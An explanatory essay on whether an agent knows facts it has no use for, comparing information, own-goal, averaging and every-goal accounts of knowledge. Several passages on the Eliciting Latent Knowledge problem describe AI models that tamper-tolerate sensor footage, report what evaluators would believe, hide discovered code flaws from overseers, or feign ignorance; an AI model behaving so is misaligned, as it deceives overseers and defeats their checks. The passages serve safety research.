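# Measuring what an agent knows by how well it could pursue goals it does not have

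## The question and where it comes from

Some theories define knowledge entirely by its usefulness, so that an agent knows something about the world to the extent that its information serves its goals. These theories seem to have the awkward implication that an agent knows nothing about any matter it is indifferent to, since no information about that matter could serve its goals. In 2022 a participant in an online discussion about artificial intelligence suggested fixing this by looking at how well the agent would do over a range of goals, including goals it does not have. The suggestion belongs to both epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and decision theory, the study of rational choice.

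### A courier and two hills

Alice is a courier who cares only about delivering parcels. Two roads, the river road and the ridge road, run from her depot to the town. Exactly one of them is open each morning, and before she looks, each is equally likely to be open. There are two hills beyond the town, east and west, and exactly one of them holds ore. Before any evidence comes in, each hill is equally likely to hold it, regardless of which road is open. On her rounds Alice has noticed rust-red streams running off the east hill, which is where the ore is.

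Alice's knowledge of the roads shows in what she does. When she has seen that the river road is open, she takes it, and if the ridge road had been open instead, she would have taken that. Where the ore is makes no difference to what she does. Imagine a second courier who is like Alice in every respect except that she never noticed the streams. Both take the same roads and deliver the same parcels, whichever hill the ore is in. Most people would still say that Alice knows something the second courier does not, and the puzzle is what makes this true.

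If the courier cared only about delivering parcels, asking her about geology would not be a reliable way to find out what she knows. She would have no reason to answer truthfully, or at all, unless her answer helped her deliver a parcel. This matters little with human couriers, who have plenty of small motives for being helpful, but it matters more with a machine trained on a single objective.

### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

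In decision theory's broad sense, an agent is anything we can describe as using information to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A person is an agent, and so is a firm or a chess program. The theory calls a goal a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the goal favours. Alice's utility function gives 1 to a day on which the parcel arrives and 0 to a day on which it does not. The numbers don't imply enjoyment. Economists and philosophers once used "utility" to mean pleasure, and many still use it to mean welfare, but in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses it for whatever motivates an agent, including duty, habit or love.

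Agents seldom know for certain which outcome an action will bring, so the theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Suppose fog hides the roads one morning, and a farmer's report leaves Alice 80 per cent confident that the river road is open. The expected utility of the river road is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the expected utility of the ridge road is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so a rational Alice takes the river road. Without the farmer's report, each road would have had an expected utility of 0.5. On a clear morning, when she can see which road is open, she can be sure of a utility of 1.

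A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Alice and her double both follow the policy "Take the open road if you can see it, and otherwise take the one more likely to be open." Someone who knew only their complete policies could not tell which of the two had noticed the streams.

The calculation with the farmer's report used probabilities and utilities, which correspond to an old division of the mind into beliefs and desires. Beliefs concern how the world is, and desires concern how the agent would like it to be. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that the two are independent, so no discovery about the facts can show an ultimate aim to be mistaken. Many desires do rest on beliefs, however. Once Alice has set out on the river road, she hopes that it is open, but only because she believes that she is on it and that the parcel has to reach the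 other end. Schwarz therefore reads Hume as speaking of basic desires, the ones an agent does not derive from any other desire. On this view, any set of beliefs can go together with any set of basic desires, so Alice can have an opinion about the ore and no interest in it.

The strangeness appears when one tries to find the opinion from outside. If an agent's utilities and beliefs fit together as the theory requires, then one can work out how strongly she believes a proposition from her utilities alone. Write U(R) for the utility Alice expects if the river road is open, U(not R) for the utility she expects if it is not, and U for the utility she expects as things stand. Schwarz derives the following formula:

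degree of belief in R = (U − U(not R)) / (U(R) − U(not R))

Suppose Alice is on the river road in the fog. If the road is open, the parcel arrives, so U(R) is 1. If it is not, the parcel does not arrive, so U(not R) is 0. As things stand she expects 0.8, so the formula returns (0.8 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.8, which is the confidence the farmer's report gave her. For the proposition that the east hill holds the ore, her prospects are 0.8 if it does, 0.8 if it does not and 0.8 as things stand, so the formula returns 0/0, which is undefined. The result would be the same if she were sure of the ore, unsure of it or wrong about it. Schwarz notes that the method works only where the agent is not indifferent to the proposition, which rules out the ore in Alice's case.

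### Why anyone wants a definition

In this case, the need for a definition of knowledge came from research on AI safety, particularly a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A machine-learning model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to human judges. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce perfect footage. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some way have taken the tampering into account, so it seems to "know" about it. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the model to report what it knows.

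The obvious method is to add a component that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, and train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the right answer. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the model has inferred into human language. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the reporter is needed.

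The problem remains open nearly five years later. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that part of the difficulty is general. If a training method goes by behaviour alone and does not favour one agent over another when both perform perfectly in training, it may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true instead of the answers it believes. This can happen even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make mistakes in other circumstances. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained language models to look for security flaws in computer code and to keep quiet about the flaws they found when the overseer seemed not to know of them. The models were meant to give other researchers a realistic way to test elicitation methods. One of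 Finke's requirements was that the models should still know more than the overseer and not lose the underlying ability to find flaws. This requirement already presupposes some way of telling when knowledge is still there, because a model that hides a flaw and a model that can no longer find it may both say nothing.

Christiano and colleagues openly leave "know" undefined. They think the work can go ahead without a definition, because every method proposed so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew the right answer. Instead, they list informal signs that a model knows the answer to a question. For example, the question should be about something real that has observable effects, and some feature of the model's computation should reliably vary with that thing. The fact should also matter to the model's training objective, so that the model would have scored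 worse without the feature that tracks it.

The tampered camera meets this last condition, because a model that overlooked the tampering would mispredict the footage, but Alice's ore does not meet it. Christiano and colleagues say that their signs are not necessary conditions for knowledge, so they do not imply that Alice is ignorant of the ore. Starting with the easy cases, as they do, is a sensible research strategy. But if a model learned some fact during training that was no use for predicting footage, it would be in Alice's position, and people might badly want to know that fact.

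In *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Demski (2022) points out that the problem relies heavily on the word "knowledge" but leaves it undefined. He tries a well-known definition by the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Alice easily meets these conditions if she believes the east hill holds the ore. With a machine, though, we don't know whether it has the belief, and Demski calls establishing this the chief challenge of the problem.

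Theories of belief do not settle the matter either. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge or belief is generally accepted, and they mention two broad families. Representationalists identify beliefs with inner states that stand for things in the world, so they must explain which of Alice's inner states stands for the ore. Dispositionalists identify beliefs with patterns of behaviour, but nothing in Alice's behaviour shows that she knows about the ore. A dispositionalist would reply that she would head for the east hill if she wanted ore, which is the main idea of the 2022 suggestion. Friedl and colleagues use "knowledge" in its common-sense meaning and represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. This is enough for their theorem, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and does not explain what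 it means to have one.

Flint (2021) gives a practical reason for wanting more in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* and the discussion beneath it. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner discovers that it has been building a model of human psychology. The owner has cause for alarm whether or not the machine ever acts on the model, so a useful definition cannot make knowledge depend on actual use. Flint would worry much less if the machine had only stored videos of people, even though the videos might contain all the data needed to construct such a model. He wants to identify something that is both informative and ready for action. He hopes to find it by inspecting the machine's internals, because a machine that meant to deceive its owner could give false answers or even lose bets on purpose to look ignorant.

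### Four accounts and where they divide

In the comments on Demski's essay, one attempted definition treats knowledge as what enables an agent to attain its own goals. Someone replied in a single sentence that one might add a distribution over goals, meaning a set of goals with weights that add up to one. Alice, the agent in the exchange's example, could then know about things that do not matter to her. The commenter loosely compared the idea to "attainable utility", a term from AI safety research for the expected value, measured by a given goal, of the best an agent could do from its current position. The commenter did not specify which goals to include or how to weight them, and gave no formula. Any more exact version is a reconstruction that has to draw on other literatures.

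There are four accounts of knowledge to compare. On the information account, knowledge is correlation with the world, or the ability to predict it, regardless of goals. Alice knows about the ore because something in her head varies with where it lies. On the own-preferences account, knowledge is what lets an agent succeed by its own standards. Noticing the streams doesn't improve Alice's deliveries, so it doesn't count as knowledge on this account. The averaging account, which develops the suggestion in the comments, measures knowledge by average success over a distribution of goals, some of which may require finding ore. On the stricter every-goal account, one agent knows more than another only if its information serves every goal at least as well.

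The accounts differ on which goals should count, and how much. On the averaging account, Alice's score depends on how much weight goes to goals that involve ore, and somebody has to choose the weights. The information account avoids this choice by leaving goals out, the own-preferences account by counting only the agent's own goals, and the every-goal account by counting all goals.

They also disagree about whether one can change an agent's goals without changing its knowledge. Asking what Alice would do if she wanted ore assumes that we could give her that desire and leave everything else about her the same. This assumption is natural on Hume's picture of the mind, but it is less obviously true of a trained neural network, or of a person who has only ever paid attention to what she cared about.

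The remaining disagreement is about what an agent's success at many goals would prove about its knowledge. An agent can reach the right hill by luck, or succeed because both hills hold enough ore to satisfy anyone.

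## Knowledge as information or prediction

The information account offers the simplest answer to the puzzle about Alice. If the ore had been in the west hill, the red streams would have run off that hill and Alice would now have a different memory, but her double's brain would be the same either way. On this account, that difference is enough for Alice to know something her double does not.

One advantage of this account is that Alice keeps her knowledge if she gives up delivering parcels, because her memory would still vary with the ore. Another is that it covers agents that lie. A machine that gives false answers may still have internal states that vary with the facts, and the kind of inspection Flint hopes for could in principle find them.

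### Measuring the connection in bits

The usual measure of such a connection is mutual information, which comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the true answer to a question had probability p, learning it removes log₂(1/p) bits of uncertainty, and the entropy of the question is the average of this quantity over the possible answers. Each hill has a probability of 1/2 of holding the ore, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the entropy is one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no question can settle. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that goes away when one learns the state of Alice's brain:

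mutual information = entropy of the ore's location − average entropy that remains given Alice's state

If red streams always run off the hill with the ore, and Alice always notices them, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the double, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the streams are instead misleading one time in five, Alice's memory points to the right hill with probability 0.8. The remaining entropy is then 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

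The calculation needs a range of possible cases, with a probability for each, because a single fact, such as the ore being in the east hill, can't be correlated with anything. The account therefore needs weights on the ways the world might have been, even though it needs none on goals.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. If Alice mistakenly takes red streams as a sign that the ore is in the other hill, she will be wrong every time, and few people would say that she knows where the ore is. But the mutual information is still one full bit, because anyone who knew about her confusion could work out the right hill from her opinion.

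### Predicting observations

One way to bring accuracy back in is to judge an agent by its predictions. Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of learning, predicts the next observation by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, with more weight on shorter programs. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski describes both as treating knowledge as the ability to predict observations. The programs are black boxes, so there is no way to see what the agent thinks is going on.

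Demski doesn't object to this as a method of learning, but he finds it solipsistic as a theory of truth, because it doesn't allow statements about other people or external objects to be true. In the vault example from the previous section, a model could predict the camera's footage perfectly, and we still wouldn't know whether it had any view about the diamond. Alice's case is a little easier, because she does better than her double if we count predictions about what she would see on digging into each hill. But she is never going to dig, so these are observations that only somebody with a different goal would make.

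An account based purely on predicting one's own observations also makes it hard to compare agents. Two agents with different sensors would each develop a private language for describing their own observations, and Demski considers it an important puzzle what translating between these languages would even mean. People get around this by using words that don't depend on where the speaker is standing, such as "west" instead of "left", but the account does not explain how such a shared language is possible.

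### Tracking the truth

Philosophers have mostly treated knowledge as a relation between a person and a true statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* presents the view that most of the modern debate starts from, that knowledge is justified true belief, and the kind of counterexample that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave one around 770. Travellers looking for water mistake a mirage for water, and when they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true, and they had a reason for it, but they seem only to have been lucky.

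Nozick's definition, which the previous section applied to Alice, excludes this case. It requires that the travellers would not have believed there was water if there had been none, but they would still have believed it because the mirage would have looked the same. The definition also excludes the confused Alice, whose belief is false.

Nozick meant "would" counterfactually. We imagine the world altered so that the statement is false, and ask what the person would then believe. Demski thinks this goes wrong for a predictive model. Suppose the model sees someone push over the first domino in a chain, and knows that nothing will interfere. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if we imagine reaching in and holding up the last domino, the model would still expect it to fall, because its evidence is about the first one. The counterfactual reading therefore implies that the model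 didn't know the last domino would fall.

Demski proposes to read "would" as a conditional probability instead. Among the cases in which the last domino stays up, we ask how often the model predicts that it will fall. Suppose someone pushes the first domino in half of all trials, the chain never fails, and the model always correctly detects whether the push happened. Then the model predicts a fall in exactly the trials in which the last domino falls, so it passes.

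Alice's belief about the ore counts as knowledge on both readings, because the ore is a cause of her belief. Her belief that today's parcel will arrive is more like the model's belief about the last domino, because she would still have set out expecting to deliver the parcel even if someone had then stopped her at the town gate. A strictly causal reading would therefore rule out much ordinary knowledge about the future, which is a good reason to prefer Demski's reading.

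On this reading, Demski merges Nozick's last two conditions into one requirement, a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. He argues that this correlation is necessary and sufficient for trusting what the reporter says, but warns that a correlation during training may not last once the system is in use. For example, a reporter that predicts what people would believe is perfectly correlated with the truth as long as nothing fools them. Alice doesn't make reports, so to apply the test to her, we would first have to find the brain state that counts as her belief about the ore.

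### Rocks and recordings

Mutual information avoids this step, because we can compute it for any physical thing, whether or not it has beliefs. Flint (2021) tested how well this works in *The accumulation of knowledge*, the sequence of essays that opens with the robot vacuum cleaner. He imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one region of it. One physical fact that might make this claim true is that the region's mutual information with its surroundings is increasing.

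Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the planet keeps making tiny changes to the rock's surface, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but Flint does not think it knows anything about them. The rock may carry less of this information than he supposes, since many other things also leave marks on it. A commenter on Flint's opening essay said that the rock does have this knowledge if we consider it in subatomic detail, though not as an ordinary object. Flint replied that knowledge in his sense has to be ready for action, and that nothing can act on the marks in the rock.

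Flint then tries counting only states, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory, that let one predict the system's next state without knowing its finer physical details. This excludes the marks in the rock. But *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* gives a stronger counterexample. One computer records everything its camera captures. Another uses the same images to build a model of its surroundings, then discards the images. The first has at least as much mutual information with its environment as the second, although the second has something much more like knowledge.

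This follows from the data processing inequality. If X is some data, Y is anything we might want to know about, and t is any procedure applied to X alone, then the mutual information between t(X) and Y is never greater than that between X and Y. Flint remarks that it would be strange if replacing data with a model always meant a net loss of knowledge. Strictly, the theorem allows the mutual information to stay the same, but it never allows a gain, even though working something out from what one has already seen often looks like a gain in knowledge.

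Several commenters on the sequence thought the account was missing a notion of accessibility. One suggested keeping mutual information as a basic notion and calling information accessible relative to a goal if having it helps the agent pursue that goal. An event that slightly rearranges a sleeping person's cells may leave information in her body, but none that helps with anything she might try to do. Another commenter doubted that knowledge could ever be neatly defined independently of goals. Flint agreed that knowledge exists relative to a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep truths about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

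A third commenter, Chloe Thompson, made a distinction that fits Alice exactly. She guessed that we would not want to say an agent lacks knowledge only because it doesn't care about the subject and so has no use for the information. In her view, the difficulty of getting an answer out should count against it, as when someone has a heap of sensor readings from a go-kart instead of a map. She first tried to measure this difficulty by the length of the shortest program that would produce the answer, but soon saw that this was the wrong measure because a very short program can take a very long time to run.

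### What a limited reasoner can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that takes such limits into account. They begin with a set of predictors, V, which contains every method of prediction available to a particular reasoner. Each predictor takes some data X, or no data at all, and gives a probability to each possible answer to a question Y. If it gives the true answer probability p, it incurs a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. Usable information is the amount by which the data reduces the loss:

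usable information = lowest average loss in V without X − lowest average loss in V with X

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and it can be much less if V is smaller. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the reasoner always be free to ignore the data.

Suppose a mining company sends Alice a survey showing which of two hills holds the ore. The file is encrypted with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt messages and a private key to decrypt them. Alice has the file and the public key but not the private key. With unlimited computing time, she could still recover the survey. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted text of this kind therefore has the same mutual information as the plain text with anything one might want to predict, which here is one bit about the ore. But no method Alice can feasibly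 run on the encrypted file predicts better than giving each hill a probability of 1/2. Her loss is one bit with or without the file, so the usable information is zero. If someone decrypts the file for her, her loss falls to zero and the usable information rises to one bit.

This matches the ordinary view that Alice doesn't know what the survey found until she can read it. Shannon's measure, however, distinguishes this cipher from the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, text encrypted with a one-time pad has no mutual information with the message, so even unlimited computing would not help. That difference would matter a great deal to an opponent with unlimited time, but Alice is equally ignorant of the message under either cipher.

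The measure also gives a better result for Flint's two computers. If the reasoner can't turn raw video into predictions of what people will do, but can consult a finished model of them, then the model contains more usable information about their behaviour than the recordings do. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, explains more carefully that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds, because it is a theorem about Shannon information, which is different from usable information.

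*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version for single cases alongside the average. It is negative when a reasoner would have done better to ignore the data. Take the Alice whose streams are misleading one time in five. When they point to the right hill, the probability she gives to the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of about 0.68 bits. When they point to the wrong one, it falls to 0.2, a loss of about 1.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits, as before. With the single-case version, we can say that good evidence has left someone worse informed on a particular occasion.

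### Whether tasks come back

To use the measure, one has to specify both V and Y. The set V describes only what a reasoner can do, not what it wants. Y is harder to keep free of tasks, because it is a question that somebody has chosen to ask. The loss scores answers to that question, and Xu and colleagues note that the quantities of information theory correspond to an agent's success in betting games. Predicting Y well is therefore a goal, though not necessarily the goal of the agent we are studying. Even Shannon's measure amounts to one particular way of weighting decisions, as a later section explains.

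Which of two things contains more knowledge can depend on the question. In the discussion beneath his opening essay, Flint compares a textbook of Newtonian mechanics with a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's path over many nights. If the question is where the moon was on those nights, the wood may well be the better source. If the question is where a cannonball will land, the textbook is very good and the wood is useless. To say that the textbook contains more knowledge overall, one has to consider many questions and decide how much each should count. Asking about the entire state of the world doesn't avoid this decision, since a bit about a dust grain's position then counts as much as a bit about the ore. A source with more total information can therefore be less useful, and later sections give examples.

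Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure information without choosing a question first. They divide the content of a dataset into what looks random to an observer with limited computing power and the structure that such an observer can learn. They call the amount of learnable structure "epiplexity". Formally, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest combined description of model and data, within a limit on computation. Randomly generated passwords contain plenty of entropy but almost no epiplexity, whereas pictures of animals contain a lot of both. Researchers can estimate epiplexity roughly by training a neural network on the data and adding up, over the course of training, how far its error is above its final level.

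This addresses Flint's complaint that information theory treats computation as adding nothing. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the learning method are both short to write down, so on the older measures the trained program contains hardly any information, which they consider plainly wrong. On their measure, computation can create structural information.

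But epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, and Finzi and colleagues say that it does not depend on whether that structure is relevant to any particular task. A robot vacuum cleaner with a detailed model of carpets could score as highly as one with a detailed model of its owner. To find out which one to worry about, the owner has to measure what each knows about people, which means choosing a Y after all.

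Requiring a question is a much smaller concession than requiring the agent to care about the answer. Once we ask where the ore is, Alice can score one bit and her double zero, even though neither wants ore. V is harder to settle in her case. Alice has never tried to find ore or had any reason to, so we have no record of what she can do with her memory of the streams. We would have to infer it from how she uses her other memories or from examining her brain, or give her a reason to look for ore and see where she goes.

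## Knowledge as success at the agent's own goals

A commenter on Demski's essay granted that knowledge might just be the ability to predict observations, but wanted at least one alternative. The commenter tried to define knowledge by what it allows an agent to do, which is the original form of the own-preferences account. On this definition, a system contains knowledge if the agent who built it can use it to work out which actions will lead to the outcomes the agent wants, and so attain its goals in the environments it is likely to meet.

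### Memory sticks and broken cars

The commenter imagines a memory stick that holds blueprints for nuclear weapons, in a universe with no life. The stick contains no knowledge because nobody is there to use it. It is like the rings of a tree, which carry information that a person could turn into knowledge but are not knowledge themselves. But if someone forgets an address that is written on a piece of paper in her office, she still has the knowledge, stored outside her head, because she can look it up when she needs it.

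Under this definition, Flint's orbiting rock is no longer a problem, since nobody can use the marks on it. Oddly, though, the piece of paper would stop containing knowledge if its owner died and nobody else could read her handwriting, even though the ink would be unchanged. Someone who thinks, as the commenter does, that knowledge belongs to agents can probably accept this.

The mention of a builder is harder to accept, at least for machine-learning models. The engineers who built the model in the vault example can't use it to find out whether someone has tampered with the camera. If they are the agent whose goals count, the model contains no knowledge of the tampering to elicit. Treating the model itself as the agent, with accurate prediction as its goal, gives a more useful answer.

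The commenter measures how much an agent such as Alice knows roughly by running her in many environments and seeing what she can accomplish by her own standards. Someone who can drive a car to the shop for food knows something about cars, and someone who can make the trip in a broken car knows more. We could carry out such trials on a computer program by restarting it from the same state each time, but with a person we have to imagine them.

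The trials may not produce a single ranking. Suppose one courier has memorised which roads flood and another has memorised which bridges close at night. The first does better in wet weather and the second does better after dark. The commenter calls this a Pareto frontier, an economist's term for a set of options where any option that is better than another in one respect is worse in some other respect. To say which courier knows more overall, we would have to decide how much each environment counts.

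To compare agents with different goals, such as Alice and Bob, the commenter gives Alice Bob's preferences, runs her in many environments, and judges the results by Bob's standards. For example, Alice might know the location of a steel mine that is unknown to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If she could make more paperclips than the machine with the same resources, she knows something it doesn't. This goes beyond the own-preferences account, because the location of the mine counts as something Alice knows even if she has no use for steel. Another reader objected that the comparison assumes a clean split between goals and beliefs, which a later section examines.

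### Committing to a view of the world

A year earlier, Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, had tried to make precise the similar idea that there is knowledge wherever something acts effectively in pursuit of a goal. In one example, a computer scans the sky for a satellite to send it a message, and has only enough power to transmit once. When the computer starts scanning, it has a fairly good chance of eventually finding the satellite, wherever it is. As observations come in, the computer settles on one position. Just before it transmits, it is very likely to succeed if the satellite is there and very likely to fail otherwise.

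Flint finds it counterintuitive that the computer's success comes to depend more and more on the world being one particular way, because we usually think that knowledge makes an agent more flexible. The same is true of someone from a community without modern technology who learns to use a search engine. She can now find housing and health care much more easily, but she would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers.

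This suggests a test. A go-kart's computer uses a camera to work out the shape of the next turn and plans its steering accordingly. Just as the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and put a left turn in its place. The kart will take the left turn badly, because it has already partly committed itself to going right, and it would have done better if it had approached a left turn from the start. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. Swapping the turn makes no difference to how well it does. In general, Flint proposes to "kidnap" an agent, put it in a different environment, and compare:

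knowledge of the original environment = success if the agent had been in the new one from the start − success after the sudden move

We repeat this for many environments similar to the original and check whether the agent is systematically worse off. Unlike mutual information, this test doesn't count recordings the agent never uses. If we fit the simple kart with sensors and a hard drive that stores everything they detect, it has more mutual information with the track than the kart that plans ahead. But it still bumps its way round as before, so it scores zero on this test.

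Alice passes the test for the roads. Suppose she has seen that the river road is open and has set out on it, and we then close it and open the ridge road. Her parcel does not arrive. If the ridge road had been open from the start, she would have taken it and delivered the parcel, so the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. If we move the ore to the west hill instead, she delivers her parcel either way, and the difference is 1 − 1 = 0.

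However, a drop in performance after a sudden move doesn't always indicate knowledge. A tree that has grown in a steady west wind has roots and a trunk that brace it against that wind. If we moved it to a place where the wind blew from the east, it would be more likely to fall than if it had grown there. The tree has adapted to its surroundings, but few people would say it knows which way the wind blows.

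Flint abandoned the definition because of a different counterexample. The crew of a sailing ship draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on it, so the test detects no knowledge. Yet anyone on board could have watched the map being drawn, and it seems strange to deny that it was knowledge only because nobody used it later. Saying that the crew would have used the map if the ship had survived doesn't solve the problem. In discussion with a reader, Flint imagined a ship that is certain to sink in a storm its crew knows nothing about, and still held that knowledge builds up on board until the ship sinks.

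Readers disagreed about what the ship shows. One reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* noticed that the argument also applies to the kart with the hard drive. We could take out the drive and find accurate recordings, so the reader asked why it should matter that the kart never used them. Like the commenters who wanted a notion of accessibility, the reader thought we should separate what a thing contains from how easily an agent can get it out. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that we count the map as knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to agents nearby. If so, to tell whether something is knowledge, we need to know who might read it as well as how its atoms are arranged.

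### Survival as the goal

Any account based on goals needs a source for those goals. A trader's goal seems clear, but the goal of a bacterium or a ship is less clear, and an observer can assign it almost any goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that if a scientist assigns the goal, information that serves it has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Some philosophers of biology appeal to evolution instead. On this view, a small black spot in a frog's field of vision means a fly because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors eat. But this makes meaning depend on a system's history and leaves out anything that did not evolve.

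Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore use one goal for everything, which is to go on existing. They call a correlation between a system and its surroundings "semantic information" if the system needs it to maintain itself. To find out whether it does, they compare what happens to the system with what would have happened if something had scrambled the correlation beforehand:

value of the information = viability with the correlation intact − viability after scrambling

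Viability measures the degree to which the system still exists after some chosen period. The main version is the negative of the entropy of the system's state. An organism can be alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, so if its entropy is high, it is unlikely to be alive.

Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If we moved them to random places in the forest, they would not find their food and more of them would die within the year, so their memories have a high value. Moving rocks from one field to another makes almost no difference to how many crumble in a year. A hurricane is more active than a rock, but it would also last about as long over any other patch of warm ocean with cool air above it. The value can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it.

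Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an animal knows which. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the animal has one living state and 1,024 equally likely dead ones. Because it knows where the food is, it always finds it and ends up in the living state, so the entropy is 0. If we scramble the correlation between the animal and the food's location, it finds the food only half the time and otherwise dies. The entropy is then 1 bit for whether it lives, plus half of the 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) needed to specify which dead state it is in, for a total of 6 bits. Losing one bit of information about the food therefore lowers the animal's viability by 6 bits.

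Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider an animal like this one that also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits at once would show how much they contribute to its survival together, but not which of them matter. So they consider every way of blurring the distinctions the system can make about its environment, and look for the one that removes the most information without reducing viability. They call the information that remains semantic, which here is the single bit about the food, and the other 1,000 bits meaningless.

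Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not offer this as a definition of knowledge, and it would be a narrow one. Someone who learns that a child is inside a burning house may run in and die. By her own standards the information was valuable, but it shortened her life, so its value for her viability is negative. They admit that the scientist still chooses the measure of viability, as an economist chooses a utility function. But they argue that their measure applies to any physical system, and that agents almost always have to survive to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to think that survival matters to most agents, but not that it is the only thing that matters to them. Alice's memory of the streams does not help her survive, so under their measure it is among the meaningless bits.

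### Do interests affect what a person knows?

Philosophers have also linked knowledge to what people want. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, mentions the fifth-century Indian philosopher Vātsyāyana, who argued against sceptics that people could never get what they want unless they knew how to get it. Weatherson's own view is that what a person knows depends on her interests, particularly on what she is trying to work out.

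The argument starts from the idea that we should be able to rely on what we know when we try to work something out. Someone planning dinner for friends starts from what she knows about their tastes and the food in the house. If knowledge required absolute certainty, she would have almost nothing to start from. But if it required some fixed lower level of certainty, her evidence that a friend has no peanut allergy might just reach that level, and cooking with peanuts on that basis would still be reckless. Weatherson concludes that the level varies with the inquiry, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and how easy it would be to check.

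The stakes in the main example are very low. Last night Anisa read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which is true. Today she plays a game with two sentences, one in red and one in blue. She has to pick a colour and say whether the sentence in that colour is true, and she wins $50 if she is right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four," and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415." Anisa picks blue, says that it is true, and wins.

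Her choice seems irrational. Books and memories are occasionally wrong, and she could have avoided the risk at no cost by picking red. Yet if she knows when the battle took place, she also knows that blue will win her $50, which is the most she can get. Weatherson sees four ways to resolve the conflict. We can say that she never knew the date, along with almost everything else that people think they know. We can deny that it is rational to do what one knows to be best. We can insist that her choice was rational. Or we can say that she knew the date last night and stopped knowing it when the game began. Weatherson thinks the last option is the least implausible.

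Many philosophers object that knowledge shouldn't come and go like this. Anisa's book, her memory and the battle are the same as they were last night, and the rules of a game seem irrelevant to whether she knows a date. Weatherson replies first that this intuition is about what knowledge consists of, and that interests can affect whether someone knows something without being part of what makes it knowledge. The second reply, which Weatherson considers stronger, is that every modern theory lets knowledge depend on factors that look irrelevant. For example, on some theories, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong. Anisa might then fail to know the date because a misprinted copy of the book stood next to hers on the shelf and she could easily have picked it up.

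This shows that the objection can't refute only interest-relative theories. But a misprinted copy affects how likely Anisa was to end up with a false belief, and the prize money does not. A critic could reasonably hold that only factors that affect this likelihood should matter.

Even if Weatherson is right, this is a different kind of dependence from the one in the own-preferences account. For Weatherson, a person's interests determine how good her evidence must be, but she can still know things she doesn't care about. Someone looking for her cat may know what year Hannibal crossed the Alps, even though that fact is irrelevant to her search. Alice can know about the ore in the same way. Her indifference makes it easier for her to know, because she isn't doing anything that would require better evidence. If she were about to put her savings into a mine on the east hill, the streams might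 no longer be enough evidence.

### Two couriers with the same score

The own-preferences account, by contrast, implies that Alice knows nothing her double doesn't. It measures how much more she knows by the difference between their scores, and the two do equally well every morning, whatever the weather.

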